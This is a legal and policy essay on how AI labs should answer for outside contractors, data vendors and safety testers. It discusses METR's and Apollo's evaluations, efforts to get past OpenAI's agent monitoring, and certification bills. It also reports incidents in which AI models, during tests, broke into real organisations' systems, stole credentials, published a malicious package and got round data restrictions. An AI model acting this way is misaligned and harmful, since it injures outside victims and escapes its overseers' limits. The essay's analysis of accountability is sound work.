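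Sometimes a contractor's own employee commits the crime. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee with a grudge who had leaked the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. A non-delegable duty may reach further, since Australia's High Court decided in *AA* that such a duty can cover a delegate's intentional crimes. The duty would then help a victim even if the contractor had sensible controls and a trusted employee abused his access.

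A non-delegable duty could also help when the work has passed through several firms. In *Baton v. Ledger SAS*, an American case, customers of Ledger alleged that two "rogue" employees of TaskUs had helped a man obtain their personal details. TaskUs was working for Shopify, which was working for Ledger, and the customers sued all three. If Ledger had owed them a non-delegable duty to protect those details, it could not have escaped liability by blaming Shopify or TaskUs.

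A hack may involve no human criminal. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a suit over OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, but if its agents did the hacking, it cannot argue that a person's free choice broke the chain of causation.

### The workers' claims

By late April 2026 workers had brought at least seven class actions against Mercor, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The data at issue allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. One claimant, Lisa Gill, wants to represent more than 40,000 people. She alleges that Mercor did not encrypt sensitive data or require a second proof of identity at login. These allegations are unproven.

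Mercor is the obvious defendant because it collected the data. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Dittman v UPMC* (2018) that an employer had to take reasonable care to protect the employee data it stored on internet-connected computers, and that the hackers' crime did not remove this duty. The court's main reason was that the employer had created the risk by collecting the data. That reason applies to Mercor's workers too, although Mercor treats them as independent contractors.

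Making the labs' duty non-delegable would probably not have changed the result, because Mercor needed the documents to hire and pay its own workers, which was not a function the labs had handed to it. A non-delegable duty on Mercor would not obviously make it liable for LiteLLM's mistakes either, because the maker of a free library is more like the manufacturer of the tool that splintered in *Davie* than a contractor hired to guard personal records. The workers would do better to prove that Mercor's own defences were poor.

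Even a worker who wins may receive very little. ComplianceHub cites a survey of American data-breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which typical payments were $1 to $5 a person. At that rate, 40,000 people would share at most $200,000. Conduent has proposed an $80 million settlement, but it would cover about 62 million people (Levine 2026, *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved*), which works out at $1.29 each before legal fees. Some claims fail entirely. A federal judge in Michigan dismissed a negligence claim by patients who had complained of more spam calls after a breach (Law360, *Healthcare Analytics Co. Beats Data Breach Suit, For Good*). A non-delegable duty changes who has to pay but does not require courts to treat spam calls as an injury.

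Mercor's workers may be unable to take their claims to court. ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients among them, says their agreement with Mercor requires arbitration, so it is bringing individual claims as a mass arbitration campaign instead of a class action. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Mercor asked a Texas federal judge to order arbitration in a separate dispute over whether its workers are employees.

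The workers' arbitration agreement is with Mercor, so a worker who sued the lab for breaching a non-delegable duty might be able to keep the case in court, although American judges sometimes let companies that did not sign an arbitration clause rely on it.

Some workers are already trying to hold the labs liable. A Texas suit includes ten unidentified AI companies as defendants, alongside Mercor and LiteLLM's maker. It alleges that Mercor made workers run software that took random screenshots, then supplied the captured material to those companies for training. If a lab had asked for that material, the claim against it would rest on its own conduct, and the workers would not need to rely on a non-delegable duty.

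Under the EU's data protection rules, a company that decides why and how to use personal data remains responsible for it when it hires another firm to process it. In 2023, after hackers had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the theft did not by itself excuse the agency, which had to prove that its security was appropriate. A lab would have this responsibility for data about a vendor's workers only if the lab helped decide what the vendor collected about them.

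The vendor's finances also affect whether it can pay damages. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described talks in July that would double Mercor's valuation, so Mercor can probably pay modest damages. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. A worker with a claim against Sama may have to share whatever is left with its other creditors.

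### Labs that lost secrets

A lab whose training material leaked from Mercor would rely mainly on its contract with Mercor. A non-delegable duty would not help, because it protects other people when a hirer outsources work, and here the hirer is the victim. If the contract capped Mercor's liability at a year's fees, the lab might recover much less than the secrets were worth. The lab could also stop sending Mercor work, as Meta did, and a vendor may fear losing such a large customer more than it fears a lawsuit.

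Neither remedy protects the public. If Bloomberg's source is right, information leaked from Mercor helped outsiders find a dangerous model. A lab negotiating a contract has little reason to consider the harm that a leak of its secrets might do to the public.

### Strangers and the restricted model

Suppose a member of the group had used Mythos to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient had died. The patient's family could sue the contractor if it had been careless with its access, and could cite *Kush* in New York. To make Anthropic liable for the contractor's carelessness, the family could argue that testing such a model carries a peculiar risk under section 416, and that controlling access is the special precaution this risk requires. The hospital could not use section 416 to recover lost income, because the section covers only physical harm.

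The family might also allege that Anthropic was itself negligent. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the security executive David Lindner said that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". This is one expert's opinion, but it would support an argument that the lab should have monitored use more closely.

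The claim could still fail on causation, because a lab could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model. In June 2026 more than 100 cybersecurity experts wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The lab's own usage records might show what its model contributed, so a court should be slow to accept the argument from a lab that failed to keep them.

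California's SB 53 would add little. It requires large developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The group reportedly used Mythos without hurting anyone, and Bloomberg did not suggest that the group copied the weights.

### Who should answer for access and storage

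Applying the five questions suggests that a lab should decide for itself who may use a restricted model. Misuse could cause grave harm, and only the lab can approve a new user or shut the model off for everyone. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Anthropic complied by disabling them for all its customers, which no contractor could have done.

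Contractors have to look after their own passwords and staff, but the lab should remain liable to outsiders if a small testing firm does this carelessly. The firm probably could not pay for the damage from a serious cyberattack, and its insurance may exclude AI. The lab should not escape liability by arguing that a lost password is collateral negligence, meaning carelessness incidental to the testing it hired the firm to do, because nobody can test a restricted model without being trusted to keep other people out of it. A bank or software company with access should be liable for its own leaks if it can pay for the damage and controls its employees' accounts, while the lab should be liable for any carelessness in giving it access or monitoring it.

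Labs might respond by refusing access to outside testers, who often need more access than ordinary customers do. A less damaging option is to require testers to work on the lab's own computers, using individual accounts that the lab can close. The lab can then see more of what the testers are doing, so the contract should prohibit it from using that information to interfere with their findings.

Liability for storing workers' personal data can usually pass to the vendor, even though identity theft can do workers serious harm. The vendor decides what to collect and how to protect it, and the lab has normally promised these workers nothing. The lab should stay liable if it orders the vendor to collect data such as face scans or screenshots and the vendor stores it carelessly. It should also check that the vendor has data breach insurance and deletes documents it no longer needs, since workers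 may be unable to get compensation from a vendor that has gone out of business.

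## Red-teaming and evaluation by outside testers

A lab may go easy on its own model because a bad test result can delay a profitable release. Outside testers have less to lose and sometimes find problems the lab's staff missed. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, a safety research group, tried to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Labs would lose this kind of help if a law required them to do all their own testing.

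A non-delegable duty would leave a lab free to hire any outside tester it likes, but it could still make those testers less independent. A lab that must pay for a tester's mistakes will want to supervise the tester, as an airline supervises its mechanics, and the public has little reason to trust an evaluation that the lab has supervised closely. How serious this problem is depends on which parts of a test the lab is responsible for.

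### The parts of a test

Before testing begins, the lab usually makes the final decision about which model to test, for which dangers and for how long, although it may let the tester choose the methods. OpenAI describes its independent lab work as "open-ended testing where outside teams apply their own methods". If a lab asks only about biological weapons, the tester is not at fault for missing the model's ability to hack.

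The lab also controls access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards and training records, which nobody else can supply. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models work against their developers, argues that outsiders need to see much more than the finished model. For example, testing the final version could not have caught the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a lab monitors the models its own staff use, which a tester cannot learn by testing the finished product.

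Often the outside tester writes the tasks and operates the computers, but sometimes the lab runs its model on tasks and machines that the tester built. Responsibility for an accident is hardest to assign in the second arrangement.

Someone must then interpret the results. If a model fails to design a pathogen, it may lack the ability, the tester may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. The tester usually gives an opinion on which explanation is correct, and the lab forms its own before deciding what to do about the model.

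The last part is reporting, which depends mostly on the contract. A tester who finds something alarming may still need the lab's permission to tell anyone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Both companies gave outsiders more access in late 2026, after the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to what labs' models do before release. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

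A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details differ a good deal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

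Transluce, another nonprofit, will start a six-week pilot with OpenAI in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff, decides any requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

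METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work".

Critics had expected more because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.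 Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

These terms would matter in a lawsuit. If OpenAI refused Transluce's request for training records that would have revealed a flaw, it would be hard to call Transluce careless for missing it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which would give a claimant a useful list. Because the board's committee will receive the full version, OpenAI could not easily say later that its directors had never heard of a danger described in it.

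### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger that the company's models might pursue aims nobody had given them. It argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that any severe, pervasive misalignment would very likely have been noticed.

Before the embedded arrangement began, METR staff reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the models' training or Anthropic's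 safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

From reading one document, METR's reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, and they thought some of it did not. But they had no independent way to find out whether the document omitted something important. If it did, and the model later hurt someone, Anthropic would be at fault for the omission, not METR for failing to guess it.

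A second review, published in November, shows what more access can add. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

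Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose this. Redaction need not be so heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR reported that, with some noted exceptions, they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

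### Testers who depend on the company they test

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this arrangement at about half of 473 plants. Auditors there were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers checked their work by repeating some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for being accurate.

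Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The experiment also concerned a quantity that a second engineer could measure again. Assessing whether a model would help a terrorist takes much more judgment, so a biased answer is harder to catch.

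The evidence on AI testers is thinner and concerns access more than money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, while AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator funded by donations can annoy a lab without losing its income, but it cannot do its job if the lab withdraws access. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

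METR's reviews of Anthropic contain much that was unwelcome to the company, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. This is encouraging, but a lab that can veto reviews may have vetoed others without the public knowing. An evaluator may also soften a draft without being asked.

Liability could give labs some reason to prefer accurate testers. A factory owner in Gujarat wanted a clean report whether or not it was true, because a bad one could get the plant into trouble with the regulator. But a lab that has to pay for its tester's carelessness loses money when a falsely clean report leads to an accident. This incentive is weaker when victims are less likely to win in court.

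### When the test itself does the damage

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the test environment. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

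In one exercise, Irregular had given the fictional target the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, found the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued even after identifying the company as real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then stole and used. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified that target as real.

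None of the victims Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. The first of these incidents was in April, but Anthropic searched its records for them only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It began the search on 23 July, found the incidents within two days, and contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported in September that the search had missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done something similar in January in an evaluation built by the same partner. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, and notified everyone affected.

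If the organisations sued in the United States, Anthropic could not plausibly call Irregular's mistake collateral negligence, because keeping the model away from real computers was part of running the test. But the rules on peculiar risks and inherently dangerous work cover only physical harm, not stolen credentials, so the organisations would probably have to prove that Anthropic itself was negligent. Anthropic's own account would help them, since it lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible, but a court would not have to treat that as an admission of liability.

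The case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August was different. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, as it normally did in such tests at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute is a government body that runs its own tests, so calling it Anthropic's contractor is awkward. A victim would have a more natural claim against the institute for connecting the model, or against Anthropic for supplying it without those safeguards if Anthropic knew how the institute would run the tests.

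On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which contractors do not seem to have been the issue. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got round restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic presents the cases as coming from its own evaluations and internal use, and the introduction names no outside tester. The company notified each agency involved, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

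The cases that Anthropic investigated suggest that the lab is usually the only party able to warn the victims. It holds the transcripts, and the victims may not know that anything has happened. Irregular was unaware of the open connection until Anthropic found it, so a contract that left the contractor to notify victims would have produced no warnings for three months.

### Does liability discourage labs from looking?

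Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability may discourage companies from investigating risks. If so, outside testing is especially likely to be discouraged, because a tester's report is a dated record of an expert telling the lab what is wrong with its model. By commissioning a report, a lab creates evidence that a plaintiff could later use to show that the lab had foreseen the harm or that the model was capable of causing it.

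Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $200 million of harm. A $3 million test would reveal the flaw, and the lab could then repair it for $20 million. Testing and any repair would cost $5 million on average and prevent $20 million of expected harm, so a lab that always had to pay for the harm would test.

But suppose that, without a test report, victims could prove their case only one time in ten. The lab's expected liability would fall to $2 million, and it would save money by not testing. On these figures, it will test only if the victims' chance of winning without a report is above 25%. The problem is therefore that a case is hard to prove against a lab that hasn't tested, and negligence law has the same weakness.

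Making the lab liable for outside testers adds little to this problem. The lab is already vicariously liable for its own testers' carelessness, so it would gain nothing by bringing the work in-house and would gain only by not testing at all.

The EU's AI Act makes testing compulsory for the most capable models. Labs can't skip compulsory tests, but they can still test half-heartedly by choosing an easy scope or an obliging tester. Plants in Gujarat could likewise choose obliging auditors, even though their audits were compulsory.

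Another reply is to limit how testers' findings can be disclosed or used in court. According to PulseAugur's summary of a 2025 note, METR acknowledged that disclosure rules could lead developers to avoid discovering risks, and suggested that labs might share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. In American law, people suing for damages over an aircraft accident may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. A comparable rule for AI could keep a tester's opinions out of court while leaving the underlying transcripts available. It should not protect a lab that read about a serious flaw and did nothing, because the victims would then be worse off than if nobody had tested.

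The most promising reply is to make labs liable for failing to look for dangers. In a 1973 asbestos case, *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court applying Texas law held that manufacturers must know what an expert would know and must test their products, so they could not plead ignorance of dangers that reasonable tests would have revealed. If a court in the example above treated the missing test as negligence and did not let the lab benefit from the missing evidence, the victims' chance of winning could rise well above 25%.

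Judges would still need to know which tests a careful lab runs. This was hard to determine when labs kept their methods private, but it becomes easier each time an evaluator publishes what it examined and what it thought was missing. Courts should be wary of demanding every conceivable test, because labs would then spend money on long reports designed to impress a judge.

### When testers should answer to the public

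A tester that carelessly lets a model access a stranger's computers should be liable for any resulting damage, like any other business. It is much less clear that a tester should pay when it fails to notice a danger and the lab releases the model.

American courts often start from section 324A of the second *Restatement of Torts*, which covers anyone who undertakes services for a client that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. If the provider is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the provider may be liable if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken on a duty that the client owed to the third party, or if somebody relied on the provider. The third condition might apply to a firm that hastily reported that a model could not help with nerve agents, if the lab dropped its own test because of the report and the model then helped someone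 make a nerve agent.

English courts have reached different results on whether safety inspectors owe a duty of care to third parties. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a surveyor for a ship classification society allowed a cracked ship to sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the society owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo. One reason was that such societies work for the safety of everyone at sea and might become more defensive if cargo owners could sue them. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as airworthy owed a duty to a passenger who was injured when it crashed. The passenger had suffered a personal injury, while the cargo owners had lost property and could rely on a settled system of shipping contracts and insurance.

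Under those cases, a person physically injured because a tester carelessly passed a model would have a better claim in England than a company that had lost money. Her claim would still face the difficulty that many AI testers give a lab a limited opinion and certify nothing, whereas the inspector in *Perrett* had a recognised role in deciding whether the aircraft could fly.

The House of Lords' worry about defensiveness applies strongly to nonprofits like METR and Transluce. If they could face ruinous claims whenever they overlooked something, they might refuse to study the most dangerous abilities, or qualify their reports so heavily that they became useless. They should therefore not normally be liable to third parties for honest mistakes about a model's behaviour, especially when they have explained what they could not examine. This protection should not cover a firm that claims to have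 run tests it never ran, or one that sells its approval to the public, since people may reasonably rely on that approval and the firm can include the cost of insurance in its price.

### Applying the five questions

The answers depend first on whether the tester is doing the lab's work or adding to it. A lab that hires a firm to find out whether its model can help make a pathogen, and does not run the test itself, has handed over a function. This is not so if the lab has done its own assessment and METR examines the same model for the public's benefit. If METR then misses something, the lab should not be liable, just as a school is not liable for a careless zookeeper on a school trip. The lab would therefore have no reason to supervise its independent critics, which removes most of the conflict between liability and independence. It could not avoid liability by calling a hired firm independent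 if nobody else was doing the job.

When a lab hands testing to outsiders, it should decide the scope and the access itself. Only the lab knows what the model was trained on and what worries its staff, and only the lab can open its records. An expert can advise the lab that a test is too narrow, but if the lab ignores the advice, the narrow scope is the lab's own negligence, and holding it responsible doesn't require the doctrine of non-delegable duties.

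Others may run dangerous tests, but the lab should normally remain liable if the tester fails to contain the model, because the possible harm is grave and a small firm probably could not pay for it. In a case like Irregular's, the lab would compensate the victims and then ask a court to divide the cost according to who had caused the misunderstanding. A large, well-insured firm that built and sealed the environment could take over the liability if the lab had told it everything it needed to know about the model. A government institute that insisted on its own methods could also take it over, since it can pay and the lab cannot give it orders.

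The lab should also stay liable for a hired tester's careless reading of the results when the test concerns grave harm and the tester either cannot pay damages or sees only what the lab shows it. The second question will seldom add anything, because the public is not in a lab's care, just as the person whose tissue went to the outside laboratory in *Farraj* was not in the hospital's care. Liability can pass to the tester when a failure would cause only minor harm, such as a clumsy translation.

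Reporting needs a separate rule because the lab may be the one withholding a warning. A tester that agreed to let the lab redact or delay its report is not at fault for staying silent. If the lab uses that right to withhold a finding that would have let people protect themselves, and they are hurt in the meantime, the lab should be accountable to them for that decision, however careful the tester was.

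## The release decision and the legal weight of an outside certificate

An outside tester can measure what a model does, but the lab still has to decide whether to release it. Suppose a tester finds that access to a model raises the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory procedure from 10% to 16%. Another expert can check that figure by repeating the test, but no test can show whether the increase is acceptable, because that depends on how useful the model is, whether the lab could limit it to approved users, and how much danger it is reasonable to impose on strangers.

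A lab can therefore make a careless decision even when all its evidence is right. The fault is then the lab's own, so an injured person needs no special rule about contractors to bring a claim against it. After release, the lab also has to keep deciding whether to leave the model available, for as long as it can still withdraw it. If it plans to publish the weights, it needs stronger evidence beforehand, because it can't withdraw them later.

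### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates the evidence from the decision fairly clearly. Staff write one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion but does not have to follow it.

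The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the release decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to send the decision, the capability report and any outside feedback to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A rewrite in February 2026 made regular risk reports the main public record and provided for outside experts to review some of them. METR's reviewers could call part of the August report inadequate, but that gave them no power to hold back a model.

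Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Once a model reaches a listed level of dangerous capability, Google releases it only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Outside testers may contribute evidence.

None of these policies gives an outside tester a veto. A tester's advice could still matter a good deal in court, since a lab that ignored a written warning would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care. A large developer that promised outside testing in its published framework and then skipped it would also violate California's SB 53.

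### California's SB 813

A lab with a non-delegable duty stays liable when the outsider it hires is careless. Some American lawmakers have considered almost the reverse, a safe harbour in which a private verifier's approval would protect the lab from lawsuits, even over the lab's own carelessness.

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called this "near total immunity" and pointed out that it would also protect businesses that used the model negligently. Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill.

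The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Only developers would have benefited from the presumption, and a claimant could have overcome it with contrary evidence. Later versions of the bill dropped the presumption too.

The law enacted on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and no lab has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A competent audit would usually have been relevant anyway, so this provision changes little.

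The legislature also changed the law's definition of an audit. An earlier version defined it as a check on whether a model met minimum safety requirements, but the final version defines it as a check on the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could do that job well without judging whether the model is safe.

### Other states and Congress

Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, on 27 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). An April analysis of the bill by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers, running from July 2027 to June 2030. A lab could use a verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only if the state had approved the verifier to assess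 that kind of harm. It could not use the verification if it had been reckless, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The verification would not help the lab against the state's attorney general.

Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea, and Fathom (2026) announced the signing of that law in April. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* and a bill before the Minnesota Legislature would license verifiers. Illinois requires outside audits instead of rewarding labs for them. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois statute as the only American AI law that requires such audits.

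The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026). Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That judgment is very close to the release decision, which the lab would still make itself. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

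The bill's immunity clause would bar lawsuits against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. The claimant would need "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than an ordinary civil case requires. The clause does not protect the lab, and the bill keeps generally applicable state laws, which should include negligence law, so victims could still sue the lab. A June draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, also shielded verifiers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

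Under the bill, verifiers may subcontract specialised work but remain "fully responsible" for it (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). So a verifier would have to answer to regulators for a subcontractor's carelessness, but hardly ever to the victims.

Other proposals rely less on private certificates. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. That month Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, and other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for government standards and compulsory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To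 Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The case for a safe harbour

A group of academics and other experts who supported SB 813 told the California committee that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate. They said independent specialists could revise their tests whenever models gained new abilities, while the state supervised them. This is a reasonable argument for using private verifiers, but it is not a reason for their approval to stop an injured person from suing.

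Predictability is a better reason, because a lab cannot know years in advance what a jury will consider reasonable. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball suggests that companies which follow a standards body's best practices could receive an "effective safe harbor". A start-up with a different approach to safety could ignore them and rely on its insurance. Ball admits that courts have tended to erode such protections over time. He also thinks that liability alone does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme costs. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also praised the original bill's predictability, but warned that care is needed in choosing who does the certifying.

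Supporters also argue that labs need a reason to volunteer for scrutiny. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes Fathom's plan, under which companies would agree to meet a higher standard of care in return for some protection from liability. Kierans and colleagues suggest a federal certificate modeled on the nuclear industry, where a cap on liability encouraged companies to adopt strict safety standards. But the nuclear scheme also makes insurance money available to victims quickly. The original SB 813 would have taken away victims' claims without creating a fund to replace them.

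Nobody knows yet whether a smaller reward would attract labs. Fathom calls Connecticut's evidence rule a meaningful incentive. CBIA, a business group, objects in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the state offers no "true legal safe harbor". The official evaluation of the pilot, due by the end of 2028, may measure how many companies took part.

### The case against

The California committee worried that verifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. California's final law lets a lab pay its verifier at market rates but forbids any fee that depends on the result. This ban removes the most obvious incentive to pass a model, but a verifier that fails one may still lose next year's contract. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories chose and paid, had the same problem.

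Certificates also go out of date. A lab can change a model's abilities by connecting it to new tools, and users may find dangerous uses that nobody tested. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier seven days to report that new information had undermined an earlier finding, and Connecticut requires verifiers to have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change. Both provisions are sensible, but they help only after somebody notices the change.

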